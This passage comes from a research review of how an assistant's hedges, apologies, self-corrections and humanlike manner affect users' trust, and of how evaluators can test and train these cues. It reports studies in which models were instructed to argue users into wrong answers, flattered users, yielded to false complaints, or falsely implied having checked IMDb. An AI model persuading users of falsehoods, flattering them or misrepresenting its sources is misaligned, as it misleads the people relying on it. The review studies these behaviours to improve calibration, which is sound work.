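Participants in this experiment also used the AI's performance on familiar items to decide whether to trust it on unfamiliar ones. Pareek and colleagues point out that this works only if the AI is about equally good at both. A user who watches an assistant correct a simple sum may trust it more on tax law, although the two tasks may have little in common.

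### When is the additional trust deserved?

An accurate correction is useful even if the assistant felt nothing and did no self-monitoring. Participants were right to accept Drew's correction because the evidence supported it, and those who did ended up with a more accurate view of spinach. In that experiment, a webpage provided this benefit.

An apology can also help a user decide when to rely on the assistant. Harland and colleagues describe this as one function of apology, alongside comforting the person and restoring social standards. If an assistant truthfully says "I used the wrong time zone", the user knows which part of the answer to check. The review lists twelve components of an apology, including a promise to reform and an offer of repair. Following through on these commitments is a separate component, called "demonstration". A user can have good reason to trust a repair that has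 already worked, but much less reason to trust a promise alone.

How much a correction should raise trust in an assistant's other answers depends on what share of its errors the assistant catches, which a user can't tell from a single correction. Suppose an assistant gives 100 answers and 20 are wrong. The small models that Yang and Jia tested retracted at most about 26% of their wrong answers without being asked. At that rate, the assistant would retract about 5, and 15 of the remaining 95 would still be wrong, so the error rate would fall only from 20% to about 16%. If it caught 15 of the 20 errors, the rate would fall to about 6%.

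Users can also trust an assistant too little. OwnYourAI describes algorithm aversion, the tendency to avoid an AI's advice after seeing it make a mistake, even if it performs better than people do. An apology that persuades such a user to return could bring their trust closer to what the assistant's performance warrants. The same apology would be harmful if the assistant were unreliable, so whether its effect on trust is good depends on how often the assistant is right.

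Repeated apologies are evidence about an assistant's performance. After several failed fixes in the 91-turn conversation, each new "I apologize for the confusion" gave the student more reason to think that ChatGPT could not solve the problem. It was reasonable to look for help elsewhere, and ChatGPT would have saved the student a lot of time by admitting after the third attempt that it was stuck.

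## Why do signs of self-awareness make an assistant seem trustworthy?

Sen and Lee's participants credited the chatbot Drew with learning from its mistakes, although the researchers had scripted both the mistake and the correction. They seem to have judged Drew much as they would judge a person. Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass showed in the 1990s that people readily treat computers this way. According to *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026), their participants were polite to a polite computer, applied gender stereotypes to one with gender cues, and favoured one on their own team. They did this even when they denied that computers deserved such treatment, which suggests the response is automatic.

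Those experiments mostly involved single sessions with simple machines. *It Felt a Bit Eerie* (2026) mentions the objection that people may respond less socially to a technology once they are used to it. In the broadest test so far, *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions*, Zhou, Corbett and colleagues (2025) pooled 146 studies published between 2003 and 2024. Each study compared how people treated an artificial agent, such as a chatbot or robot, with how they treated a human partner who performed equally well.

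On average, people were as willing to rely on agents as on people. But they attributed less agency and responsibility to agents, found them less competent and likeable, and behaved less generously towards them. People therefore apply only some social rules to machines. They may rely on an assistant as much as on a colleague while holding it less accountable, which makes it odd to accept its apology.

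### What an admission costs

Admitting a doubt or a mistake can make a colleague look less able, so people seldom do it without a reason. The usual reason is that they have noticed a problem, and a listener can fairly conclude that they check their own work.

Research on human advisers suggests that people make good use of signs of self-awareness when deciding whom to rely on. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) describes studies in which people relied more on advisers whose confidence matched their accuracy. In some of these studies, people could tell good advisers from bad ones without learning the right answers. In one, advisers guessed the year of a historical event and gave a range around the guess, and a range of 900 years probably meant that the adviser didn't know.

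How much an admission should change a listener's mind depends on how much more often careful speakers make one than careless speakers do:

odds after the admission = odds before × (chance of it from a careful speaker / chance of it from a careless one)

Suppose a listener thinks a new colleague is equally likely to be careful or careless. If careful colleagues admit a mistake in 30% of projects and careless ones in 5%, one admission raises the odds that the colleague is careful from 1:1 to 6:1, or a probability of about 86%. If an assistant with a working internal check would write "I made a mistake" in 30% of conversations, and one without it in 25%, the admission raises even odds that the assistant has such a check to only 1.2:1, or about 55%. A user who judges the assistant's admission as they would the colleague's will trust the assistant far too much.

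The two rates may well be close for an assistant, because it has no reputation to protect within the conversation and can learn the words from human writing without learning the habit of checking. Sun and Wang (2026), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, add that people's fairly stable dispositions and beliefs help others interpret what they say. A conversational agent can change its tone or position quickly in response to the user, so its manner in one reply is a weaker guide to the next.

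However, a signal can be reliable without any penalty for sending it. People believe smoke alarms because when one goes off, the cause is usually smoke. Hedges would be credible for the same reason if the model's uncertainty reliably produced them. Reward models do penalise hedges, but they do so on right and wrong answers alike, which makes hedges rarer without making them more accurate.

### Seeing a mind in self-reflective text

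Some readers also take self-reflective writing as a sign of consciousness. *Identifying Features That Shape Perceived Consciousness in Large Language Model-Based AI* (Kang, Yun and colleagues, 2025) used 99 passages from conversations with Claude 3 Opus, a model from 2024. Three researchers scored each passage from 1 to 5 on eight features, including empathy, knowledge, fluency and "metacognitive self-reflection", defined as recognising oneself as a distinct entity and reflecting on one's internal states. Then 123 adults in South Korea, who knew that an AI had written the passages, rated how conscious it seemed in each.

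Kang and colleagues fitted a separate regression for each reader to see which features went with higher ratings. The eight features together predicted the ratings of 82 readers. Self-reflection was a significant positive predictor for 39 of them, about a third of the whole sample, and expressions of emotion were for 35. Displays of knowledge lowered the ratings of 39. The researchers don't report an average effect size, so the results show how common these responses were but not how strong.

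The passages were also unedited, and those that reflect on internal states may differ from the others in many ways that the eight scores don't measure. An experiment comparing the same passage with and without the reflection would give stronger evidence. Everyday cues, such as "I'm not certain" in an answer about time zones, may have a much weaker effect than a passage in which Claude contemplates its own existence.

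Asking people about consciousness may put the idea in their heads. In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025), 1,100 people in ten countries chatted with GPT-4o for about four minutes. On a rating scale, 75% described it as conscious to some degree. But when an open question asked what had made it seem human or not, fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness. Participants instead mentioned how the conversation flowed (32%), whether the chatbot understood their perspective (24%) and how fast it replied (23%). A check-in could thus make an assistant seem more human by showing interest in the user's perspective, even if the user never thinks about whether it has a mind.

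### From a perceived mind to trust

If people trust an assistant because they think it is conscious, those who think it is more conscious should follow its advice more often. *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* (Colombatto, Birch and Fleming, 2025) tested this with 410 adults in the United States. Participants judged which of two countries had the larger or smaller population, saw what they believed was ChatGPT's choice, and could then change their own. The advice came from earlier participants and was right 62% of the time, about as often as the participants themselves. Participants also rated how conscious they thought ChatGPT was, from 1 to 100, and how capable they thought it was of 20 other mental states.

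People who rated ChatGPT as more conscious did not take its advice more often. The correlation was slightly negative (−0.10), and the data were about 50 times more likely if there was no correlation than if there was a positive one. Those who considered it more intelligent took its advice more often, while those who thought it could feel things like happiness or guilt took it somewhat less often. But people who rated it as more conscious did say they trusted it more in general (a correlation of 0.25), so from a questionnaire alone, perceived consciousness would have seemed to lead to reliance.

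These are correlations, and the task was purely factual. An assistant's apparent feelings might matter more to someone seeking advice about a divorce. But two experiments that changed the assistant itself also suggest that seeming human and seeming capable have different effects.

Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions*, instructed a Gemini chatbot to show low, medium or high warmth and competence in conversations with 58 people. Going from low to high warmth raised ratings of its human-likeness by 1.3 points on a seven-point scale, while competence had no significant effect. Trust rose by 2.3 points with competence and by 0.6 with warmth. In a second group of 57 people, participants trusted the chatbot about half a point more when it showed an understanding of their thoughts and feelings, but no more when it seemed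 to share those feelings. The competence effect is probably larger than it would be in practice, because few assistants are instructed to perform badly.

In a second experiment, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues measured behaviour as well as ratings. Some of the 2,400 participants, who came from six countries, used a chatbot with a name, an informal tone, varying response times and a warm, inquisitive manner, while others used a plain, factual version. People rated the first version as more human, by about 0.4 points on a five-point scale, and wrote more to it, but they did not see it as more competent, intelligent or conscious. In a game with real payoffs, they entrusted the two versions with almost exactly the same number of points, and the sample was large enough to rule out even a small difference.

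However, the conversations were about harmless subjects such as food, and handing points to a chatbot differs from following its medical advice. The average may also hide opposite effects, since some of the humanlike designs increased stated trust in Brazil and one reduced it in Japan. With about 100 people per version in each country, these results are only suggestive. *Humanizing Machines* (2025) notes that even the hedge "maybe" sounds polite to Americans but evasive to Koreans.

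Other experiments have found that small cues can improve how people rate an assistant's answers. Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues (2024), in *Believing Anthropomorphism*, showed 2,165 Americans answers from a simulated assistant. People rated the information as more accurate when they heard a voice as well as reading the text. When the assistant called itself "I" instead of "the system", they rated its answers as more accurate and less risky, but in only one of the contexts tested. *Humanizing Machines* goes further than this result in stating that first-person and emotional language raises credibility. Cohn, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust calibration for large language models*, repeated the comparison with 1,530 people and found consistently lower ratings among those aged 18 to 26.

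That might mean familiarity weakens the response, but other evidence suggests the opposite. The South Korean readers who used chatbots more, or knew more about them, thought it more likely that Claude was conscious. In the ChatGPT study, ordinary chatbot use made no clear difference, and only users of companion apps such as Replika attributed more consciousness to ChatGPT.

Sources also disagree about what happens after a mistake. Colombatto and colleagues cite an experiment in which people lost trust more slowly when the agent making errors was humanlike. *Humanizing Machines* cites work suggesting that a humanlike manner raises expectations, so that a single failure makes users angrier. Both could be true, since a person can be angry with an assistant and still follow its next suggestion.

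These results make it unlikely that cues raise reliance mainly by making an assistant seem conscious, but they could raise it by making the assistant seem capable. Users who see an assistant correct itself may conclude that it is good at finding errors, and Drew received higher expertise ratings after correcting itself. However, none of these mind-perception experiments varied hedges or corrections while measuring reliance, so this explanation still needs a direct test.

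### Trust in an assistant that is always wrong

Jones and colleagues tested whether experience corrects users who overestimate an assistant's ability. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI model. The researchers instructed the model to argue for the right answer in each of the first four conversations with some participants, and for the wrong answer with the others. On the fifth question, the model always disagreed with the participant.

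Some participants learned the right answer after each conversation, and others never did. The table shows how often they adopted the model's answer to the fifth question.

| Fifth question | Feedback after each conversation? | Model had always been right | Model had always been wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| One the participant was unsure about | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| One the participant was unsure about | No | 90% | 89% |
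| One the participant had answered correctly with high confidence | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| One the participant had answered correctly with high confidence | No | 38% | 48% |

With feedback, people relied much less on the model that had been wrong. Without feedback, its record made no significant difference. In the last row, nearly half of the participants gave up a correct answer, which they had been 95% sure of on average, to follow advice from a model that had been wrong four times.

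They noticed some of the signs. Without feedback, people were more likely to reject a false claim than a true one during the first four conversations, when they were discussing questions they felt sure about. In one experiment, they also said afterwards that the misleading model had been wrong more often than the accurate one. But this did not make them rely on the misleading model less. Colombatto and colleagues found something similar. Their participants also received no feedback, and although over a third of the advice was wrong, they took it no less often in the second half of the task than in the first.

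Reliance was high from the start. In a further experiment with GPT-5 and human advisers, people who initially disagreed with their adviser switched to its answer after the first conversation in 83% of cases with GPT-5 and 50% with a human. Nearly everyone who talked to GPT-5 recognised it as an AI. A perfect record added little trust in the planned analysis, although a later comparison suggested that it increased trust in GPT-5 somewhat. Bad experiences therefore seem to reduce trust more reliably than good ones increase it, but only if people find out that they were bad.

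The set-up was deliberately harsh. The models were told to persuade, participants could not look anything up, and no commercial assistant is wrong every time. High initial trust may be sensible when an assistant is usually right, but people might not notice if it were less reliable on the subject they were asking about.

The models sometimes gave in and admitted that the participant's answer was right, despite their instructions, and this was strong evidence that the model's original answer was wrong. It happened in 8% of the conversations in which a model was defending a false answer, and in only 1 of the 1,467 in which it was defending a true one. People responded sensibly, adopting the model's original answer in 8% of disagreements after it gave in, compared with 71% otherwise. But the absence of an admission was little reassurance, because models defending a false answer did not give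 in 92% of the time, and GPT-5 did not give in once in 702 conversations. The same was true of the retractions that Yang and Jia studied.

### When users never learn the outcome

Jones and colleagues point out that feedback is often missing outside the laboratory. The results of financial, dietary or career advice may take years to appear. A failed job application has many possible causes, and some historical, political or personal questions never get a definite answer. People also tend to ask assistants about things they don't know, which makes them less likely to notice a mistake.

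A user cannot learn what an assistant's cues mean without finding out whether its answers were right. Someone who asks for recipes will discover how often "this should take about 40 minutes" is wrong, and can adjust. But someone who asks whether to apologise to a sister may read "I'm fairly confident" a hundred times without learning how often that confidence was justified, and can only interpret the phrase as if a person had said it.

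The assistant's own corrections may then become the user's main feedback. If 20 of an assistant's 100 answers are wrong and it corrects 5 of them, a user who counts the corrections will estimate an error rate of 5% instead of 20%. An assistant that never corrected itself would appear to make no mistakes. Apologies for mistakes that didn't happen would raise the estimate. Jones and colleagues did not vary such cues, so how people combine them over many conversations is still an open question.

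Some everyday users report losing trust when they find out about errors. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, about false but plausible answers from language models. Among those who used the models, 49% said that such errors had not changed their trust, 20% reported a slight loss and 31% a significant one. Some lost trust during the survey itself, when the researchers showed them an example. One person who had relied on ChatGPT for summaries wondered whether to stop using it. This user had presumably been at risk of false answers all along without knowing it.

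### Friendliness and agreement

Cues often come with praise or agreement, as in "You're absolutely right, I apologise." In the conversations that Jones and colleagues analysed, the odds that a model would persuade someone were about 2.5 times as high if it opened with flattery. They did not assign flattery at random, so it may not have caused the difference. GPT-5 was also still very persuasive, although it flattered people in 8% of conversations, compared with 40% of comparable conversations for the older GPT-4.5.

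Sun and Wang had 224 people discuss self-driving cars with an agent based on GPT-4o, and randomly assigned the agent a complimentary or neutral tone. The agent also either sided with the participant's opinion or kept presenting both sides. Participants then rated how authentic it seemed on a seven-point scale.

| | Sided with the participant | Presented both sides |
|---|---|---|
| Complimentary | 3.55 | 4.03 |
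| Neutral | 4.09 | 3.71 |

Agreement made the neutral agent seem more authentic but the complimentary agent seem less authentic. Sun and Wang suggest that people accept a single friendly signal at face value but become suspicious when several come together. The interaction was small, explaining about 2% of the variation, and it affected trust only indirectly, through perceived authenticity, which went with higher trust. Separately, compliments made the agent feel more like a social presence, which also went with higher trust.

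The experiment was about opinions, and the agents did not apologise or correct facts. If the pattern carries over, an effusive apology that gives in to the user may arouse some suspicion, while a plain "It's 9 a.m., not 11" will seem sincere. That would help when the user's complaint is right, but when it is wrong, the plain version may mislead more because it gives the user less reason to wonder whether the assistant is just being agreeable. In the experiment, the neutral agent that participants rated most authentic was instructed to agree with whatever opinion they expressed.

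## How can an evaluator test whether a cue deserves trust?

An evaluator has to study the assistant and its users together, because a cue can be accurate and still mislead people, or inaccurate and still help them. The work has four steps:

1. Label the cues in a set of transcripts, and check that different people label them the same way.
2. Compare how often answers with and without each cue are right.
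3. Give the assistant matched tasks after the cue and measure what it does.
4. Show people the same answers with or without the cue, at random, and measure what they do.

### Labelling the cues

Some cues are much easier to label than others. The two annotators in the study by Alnasser and colleagues agreed in 97% of cases on whether a reply contained an apology. They agreed in only 69% on whether the reply had kept, softened, dropped or replaced the original claim. Some agreement is luck, so researchers usually report kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement:

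κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two people each marked 22% of answers as hedged at random, they would agree on about 66% of the answers (0.22² + 0.78²). If they actually agree on 90%, their kappa is (0.90 − 0.66) / (1 − 0.66), or about 0.71. Alnasser and colleagues' annotators reached a kappa of 0.91 for apologies and 0.54 for claims.

Degrees of certainty are harder to label. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, had three annotators per language sort models' phrases into weak, moderate and strong certainty. Agreement between annotators (kappa) ranged from 0.26 in Mandarin to 0.45 in English. Most of the disagreement was between moderate and strong, so labels should be more reliable if an evaluator only needs to separate weak-certainty phrases from the rest. For finer distinctions,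 *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) provides a large set of human-annotated hedges and a small model that converts hedges into confidence scores.

A reply can also contain conflicting cues. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) examined replies to users who had stated something false while asking for information, and found that 29.4% of the replies both affirmed the statement and pushed back against it. A single label for the whole reply would hide this, so the researchers labelled individual phrases. Agreement between pairs of native speakers in five languages ranged from kappa 0.80 to 0.89.

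A language model can do most of the labelling if people check a sample that includes replies in which the model found no cue. Biswas and Lin used a model to classify how users responded to 489,283 real answers. One person checked 200 responses labelled as requests for evidence or confirmation and agreed with 89% of the labels, and checked 200 labelled as objections and agreed with 92%. These checks don't show how many such responses the model missed. If a model missed hedges, those answers would be counted as unhedged, which could make hedged and unhedged answers look more alike than they are. Annotators also shouldn't know which answers are right, since that could affect whether they read "should be" as a hedge.

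### Comparing answers with and without the cue

Suppose an assistant gives 1,000 answers, of which 200 are wrong. It hedges on 60 of the wrong answers and 160 of the right ones. Hedged answers are then right in 160 of 220 cases (73%), and unhedged answers in 640 of 780 (82%).

Overall, 80% of the answers are right, compared with 73% of those with a hedge and 82% of those without. The presence or absence of a hedge should therefore change users' behaviour only slightly. Of the 200 errors, 140 have no hedge, and the hedges' AUROC is only 0.55.

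The evaluator should also report how precise the comparison is. With 1,000 answers, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between hedged and unhedged answers runs from about 3 to 16 points. With 100 answers and the same percentages, the margin of error would be about 20 points either way, too wide to show whether the hedge is informative.

### Useful cues without introspection

The difference between 73% and 82% could arise even if the assistant did not detect its own uncertainty. Suppose that half of the 1,000 questions are about obscure subjects, where the assistant is right 70% of the time, and half are about familiar ones, where it is right 90% of the time. It hedges 190 of the obscure answers, of which 133 are right, and 30 of the familiar ones, of which 27 are right. These figures add up to the totals above, but within each half, hedged and unhedged answers are right equally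 often. The hedge would then only be a sign that the subject is obscure, though that would still help a user who couldn't judge this themselves.

An evaluator can train another model to estimate, from the text alone, whether each answer is right, and then check whether the assistant's hedges make that estimate more accurate. This helps the evaluator avoid treating a hedge that only reflects the question as evidence of self-monitoring.

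A separate model can often predict well whether an assistant's answers are right. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) reports that Qwen2.5-72B predicted whether Llama 3 70B's answers were right better than Llama itself did. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using either its own hidden states or those of another model reading the same question. Over whole test sets, the other model's states were usually about as informative as the model's own.

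However, that comparison can hide self-knowledge, because the models were right or wrong together on about 80% of factual questions. Signs that one model would struggle therefore also predicted that the other would. When Ashuach and colleagues looked only at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong, a model's own states had a small but significant advantage for facts and none for maths. An evaluator should examine such questions separately before concluding that a model has no special self-knowledge.

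This matters little to a user who just wants to know which answers to check. A claim that a model monitors itself requires evidence from inside the model, and beating an outside predictor is not enough. Singh and colleagues point out that a model uses its hidden states for every task, including judging the sentiment of a text, which nobody calls introspection. The evaluator would have to change the internal signal and see whether the wording changes with it, as Yang and Jia did with retractions, and also rule out that an unusual prompt has the same effect.

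### Measuring what the assistant does next

An apology or promise also concerns later answers, so the evaluator needs to give the assistant new tasks where it could make the same mistake. After an error about Lisbon and Denver, for example, the evaluator could ask a matched question about Madrid and Phoenix.

In a second invented example, an evaluator sets up 900 conversations in which the assistant makes the same kind of mistake, then randomly assigns each conversation one of three continuations before the matched task.

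| After the mistake | Conversations | Mistake repeated |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 300 | 120 (40%) |
| Correction alone | 300 | 54 (18%) |
| Correction and apology | 300 | 51 (17%) |

Repetition is 23 points lower in the last group than in the first, but the correction accounts for 22 of those points and the apology for only 1. Comparing just these two groups would credit the apology with the whole reduction. The 95% confidence interval for the apology's effect runs from a 5-point increase in repetition to a 7-point reduction, so the apology may have had no effect. To measure its effect to within 2 points, the evaluator would need about 2,800 conversations in each group.

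The evaluator should insert or delete the apology rather than wait for the assistant to apologise. If the assistant chooses when to apologise, as in the games that Ufeoshi and colleagues ran, it might do so mainly in situations where it would have improved anyway.

Deleting a cue can also show whether a behaviour depends on it. Yu, Nakanishi and Cheng (2026), in *Revisiting Anthropomorphic Reflection Markers in Large Language Model Reasoning*, prevented two small DeepSeek-R1 models from writing words such as "wait", "hmm" and "alternatively". The larger model's accuracy rose from 63.7% to 66.0% on a set of difficult reasoning tasks and fell from 91.2% to 89.5% on school maths. The models could still check their work using different words, so an evaluator who only counted "wait" would have wrongly concluded the checking had stopped.

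Yu and colleagues also tried banning other, equally common words. On the reasoning tasks, this raised the larger model's accuracy to 64.9%, a gain about half the size of the original. Without this comparison, they might have attributed the whole original gain to banning reflective words.

Everything else in the conversation should stay the same, including where the correction appears. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) tested how six models responded to a tool's error message. With the message in its usual place, five of them retried after a temporary fault in at most 37% of cases. When the software put the error in a separate note, these five almost always responded correctly. If the apology group received its correction in a different kind of message, the evaluator could mistake an effect of placement for an effect of the apology.

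The mistakes need to be comparable too. Gumaan gave every model the same failed calls because the stronger models' own mistakes would have been rarer and harder. But planted mistakes can make models look better at correcting themselves, as in Tsui's tests, so including both planted mistakes and the models' own is worthwhile.

### False complaints and new conversations

A test of an assistant's apologies should include some mistaken complaints from the user. Suppose an assistant apologises after 95% of justified complaints and 90% of mistaken ones. An evaluator who tested only justified complaints would see the 95% rate and could conclude that the assistant recognises its mistakes, when it actually apologises after almost any complaint.

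Alnasser and colleagues made this kind of comparison easier by saving each model's first answer and applying every challenge to that same answer. After a challenge, GPT-5.2 abandoned its claim in 0.8% of replies, and a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model did so in 40%. A low rate is good only if the challenges are mistaken. An assistant that never abandons a claim would pass a test made up only of mistaken challenges while keeping all its errors, so the evaluator needs to include justified challenges too.

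An evaluator should give the matched task both in the same conversation and in a new one. If repetition falls to 17% in the same conversation but returns to 40% in the new one, the assistant was using the earlier messages and had learned nothing lasting. Without the new conversation, an evaluator could easily believe a promise to do better "from now on". If the assistant can save notes, the evaluator should run the test with that feature on and off.

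### Measuring what people do

Records of ordinary use can't establish how a cue affects people. Biswas and Lin found that users questioned or disputed 28.7% of the answers that made a checkable claim. Both reactions tended to occur alongside expressions of uncertainty, and the link was slightly stronger for requests for evidence than for objections. But hard questions may cause both the hedges and the users' doubts, and the records don't show whether anyone followed a link or checked another source. Ammari and colleagues face a similar problem with apologies and students' later use of ChatGPT. Randomly assigning who sees the cue solves this problem, because the two groups then differ in other ways only by chance.

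To continue the first invented example, one group of users sees the 1,000 answers with their hedges, and another sees the same answers with the hedges deleted.

| | Chance of being right | Accepted with hedges deleted | Accepted with hedges shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 220 answers written with a hedge | 73% | 80% | 50% |
| 780 answers written without one | 82% | 80% | 90% |

The evaluator can now compare the change in acceptance with the change in accuracy that the cue indicates:

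unwarranted trust = change in acceptance − change in the chance of being right

For the unhedged answers, acceptance rises by 10 points but the chance of being right rises by only 2, so 8 points of the increase are unwarranted. For the hedged answers, acceptance falls by 30 points but the chance of being right falls by only 7. The difference is −23, which means people became too suspicious of them.

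The formula assumes that acceptance should change by one percentage point for each percentage point of accuracy. That makes sense for a large group of people who differ in how sure they need to be before accepting an answer. If their thresholds are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, 82% of them should accept an answer with an 82% chance of being right.

A single user does better to compare the time a check takes with the time a missed error wastes. If a check takes one minute and always finds an error, and a missed error wastes four minutes, checking is worthwhile when the chance of error is above 25%, so this user should check every hedged answer and no unhedged ones. If a missed error wastes ten minutes, the user should check everything and can ignore the hedges.

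The same subtraction works for apologies. Suppose people accept the assistant's next answer 70% of the time after a correction alone and 78% after a correction with an apology. If the answer can be wrong only by repeating the old mistake, the apology makes it 1 percentage point more likely to be right, so 7 points of the 8-point increase in acceptance are unwarranted. Because the 1-point estimate is uncertain, the unwarranted increase could be anywhere from 1 to 13 points, even if the acceptance rates are exact.

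### Including right answers

Hedges can help overall even if they lead users to trust some answers more than they should. If people respond only to the wording, users who see the hedges accept 126 of the unhedged errors, compared with 112 for users who don't see them. But they accept 30 of the hedged errors, compared with 48, so they accept four fewer errors in total. They also accept 16 more right answers.

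The evaluator would miss this last benefit in a study that used only wrong answers. Such a study could also make a harmful cue look useful, because a cue that made people reject every answer would seem to help them spot errors. Poelitz and colleagues avoided this in their puzzle study by taking the share of right placements that people accepted and subtracting the share of wrong placements they accepted. In the invented example, that difference rises from 0 to 4 points when users can see the hedges.

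An evaluator can also ask people for their own answers before showing them the assistant's, as Jones and colleagues did, to distinguish people who follow the assistant from those who already agreed with it.

### Why trust ratings are not enough

A questionnaire can show that an apology made people feel better about an assistant, but not whether they then accepted more of its mistakes. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) points out that people may also rely on a system they distrust because they have to. One student in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* said, "If I am stuck at 2 AM, AI is my only option".

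The review *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026) describes a three-question trust scale that responds to changes in a system's trustworthiness and predicts whether people intend to rely on it. The review still concludes that a trust score alone cannot establish good judgement, which depends on whether people's trust follows evidence about the system's performance and whether their actions suit the risk.

Evaluators can collect trust ratings and behaviour in the same study. In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), people who had to report their trust relied on the AI about as much as people who did not, and their final decisions were correct 61.9% of the time, compared with 60.2%. Asking about trust therefore seems unlikely to distort the behaviour being measured.

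### Tests that combine the model and the user

A few existing studies already join the two sides. Rathi and colleagues calculate an "overreliance risk" for strongly worded answers:

overreliance risk = share of these answers that are wrong × share that people rely on

For GPT-4o in English, 11.3% of such answers were wrong and people relied on 66.3% of them, which gives a risk of 7.5%. In Japanese, 14.9% were wrong and people relied on 78.9%, for a risk of 11.7%. GPT-4o hedged more in Japanese, but the same bilingual participants were more willing to rely on hedged answers in Japanese than in English. An evaluator who looked only at the model's wording would have expected Japanese users to be safer.

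Multiplying the two shares assumes that people rely on wrong answers as often as right ones. Participants could not do otherwise, because they saw only the opening words of each answer, such as "I think it's", and chose whether to rely on it or look the answer up. People who can read the whole answer may reject some of the wrong ones. Error rates and reliance rates also came from different sets of questions.

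*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) tests whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy more closely than people's confidence in the model does. The model's confidence generally did, but the gap narrowed when the researchers worded each explanation to fit the model's confidence. This method tests whether a cue gives people accurate beliefs, but not whether they act on them.

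*Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues, 2025) introduces AnthroBench, which covers a wider range of human-like language. One language model plays the user in five-turn conversations, and three others label the assistant's replies for 13 behaviours, such as expressing empathy or claiming internal states. A label counts if two of the three agree. A count of first-person pronouns is the fourteenth measure. Most of the behaviours usually first appeared after the opening turn, so a single-reply test would miss many of them.

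Ibrahim and colleagues also had 1,101 people talk to either a more human-like or a less human-like version of an assistant, and confirmed that the behaviours they had measured made it seem more human. They did not record whether its answers were correct, so AnthroBench cannot show whether an impression of competence is deserved.

*Pushback in a Haystack* measures both the wording of replies that correct a user's mistake and what the user believes afterwards. Its study with 300 people suggests that mixing a correction with praise or hedging may leave the false belief in place. An assistant's correction of its own mistake could fail in the same way if the apology around it is longer and clearer than the new answer. To test that, an evaluator would need to show one group only the new answer, then ask all participants what time the call is.

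## Can training make the cues accurate?

If tests show that an assistant's hedges carry little information, its developer can write better instructions for the model or train it further. Writing instructions takes less work because it leaves the model unchanged. Liu and colleagues, who measured how poorly models hedge, also developed MetaFaith, a method for writing such instructions.

### Prompting a model to reflect

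MetaFaith uses one language model to write instructions for another. Some versions of the instructions ask the model to reflect on its confidence before answering. Others describe it as an agent that is highly sensitive to its own uncertainty, and the most effective version adds examples of hedges. The developer gives the model these instructions at the start of every conversation.

Liu and colleagues report a relative increase of up to 61% in cMFG, the faithfulness score that gives uncertain answers as much weight as confident ones. For example, a rise from 0.40 to 0.64 would be a 60% increase. Averaged over all sets of questions, the largest gain for any model was 0.30 over no instruction to hedge and 0.24 over a simple instruction to hedge. The models' answers stayed about as accurate, and human judges preferred the new answers to those from the simple instruction in 83% of comparisons.

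Liu and colleagues tested whether the talk of self-reflection mattered by removing it from the best version and keeping the examples of hedges. The table shows faithfulness scores on PopQA, the questions about little-known people and works.

| Model | Simple instruction to hedge | Examples of hedges only | Full instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.60 | 0.66–0.67 | 0.72–0.73 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.57 | 0.68–0.69 | 0.75 |
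| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.63–0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.53 | 0.68–0.69 | 0.72–0.74 |

The self-reflection helped all four models, and the researchers conclude that it is crucial. But the examples alone produced between half and about three quarters of the gain, so much of the improvement seems to come from showing models how to hedge. The scores also can't show how much of the improvement comes from choosing the right answers to hedge, because a model that put "it's about fifty-fifty" in front of every answer would score 0.75.

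Methods for matching a model's confidence to its accuracy may not help with this problem. When Liu and colleagues tried two of them on PopQA, GPT-4o mini's faithfulness score fell from 0.57 to 0.13 with one and 0.21 with the other.

### Training on the model's own disagreements

Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, changed the model itself. Their method, faithful uncertainty tuning, builds training examples from the model's own answers:

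1. Sample ten answers to each question.
2. For each answer, calculate the share of the other nine that do not contradict it.
3. Choose the hedge that people associate with that share, such as "possible" for 0.40 to 0.55 or "likely" for 0.55 to 0.70.
4. Add the hedge to the answer and fine-tune the model on the results.

Suppose seven of the ten answers date a novel to 1961 and three to 1962. Each 1961 answer agrees with six of the other nine (0.67), so it gets the hedge "likely". Each 1962 answer agrees with two of the other nine (0.22), so it gets "unlikely". The model trains on all ten, so it should still answer 1961 about 70% of the time, but now with a hedge that matches how often its answers agree.

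The researchers tested three open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. On PopQA, the models scored 0.52 or 0.53 before training and 0.55 to 0.59 when asked to express uncertainty. After training, they scored 0.71 to 0.79. Including the hedge within the answer worked better than adding it as a separate sentence at the end. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the improvement carried over to two other sets of factual questions, and accuracy fell by only 0.5 to 3.6 percentage points.

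For example, when asked who directed *Two of Us*, the largest model originally named Bruce Beresford without a hedge. When told to express uncertainty, it named John Henderson "according to IMDb", as if it had looked the film up, and added that it could not be certain. After training, it wrote that it was "unlikely" that Bryan Elsley was the director. This doubt, though oddly worded, was justified because the model had given three different names.

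Because the examples come from the model's own answers, this method avoids training it to hedge on facts it has already learned, but the examples would go out of date if further training changed the model's answers. A wrong answer that appears in all ten samples also gets the label "certain", so the hedges can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones any better than the model's own confidence does.

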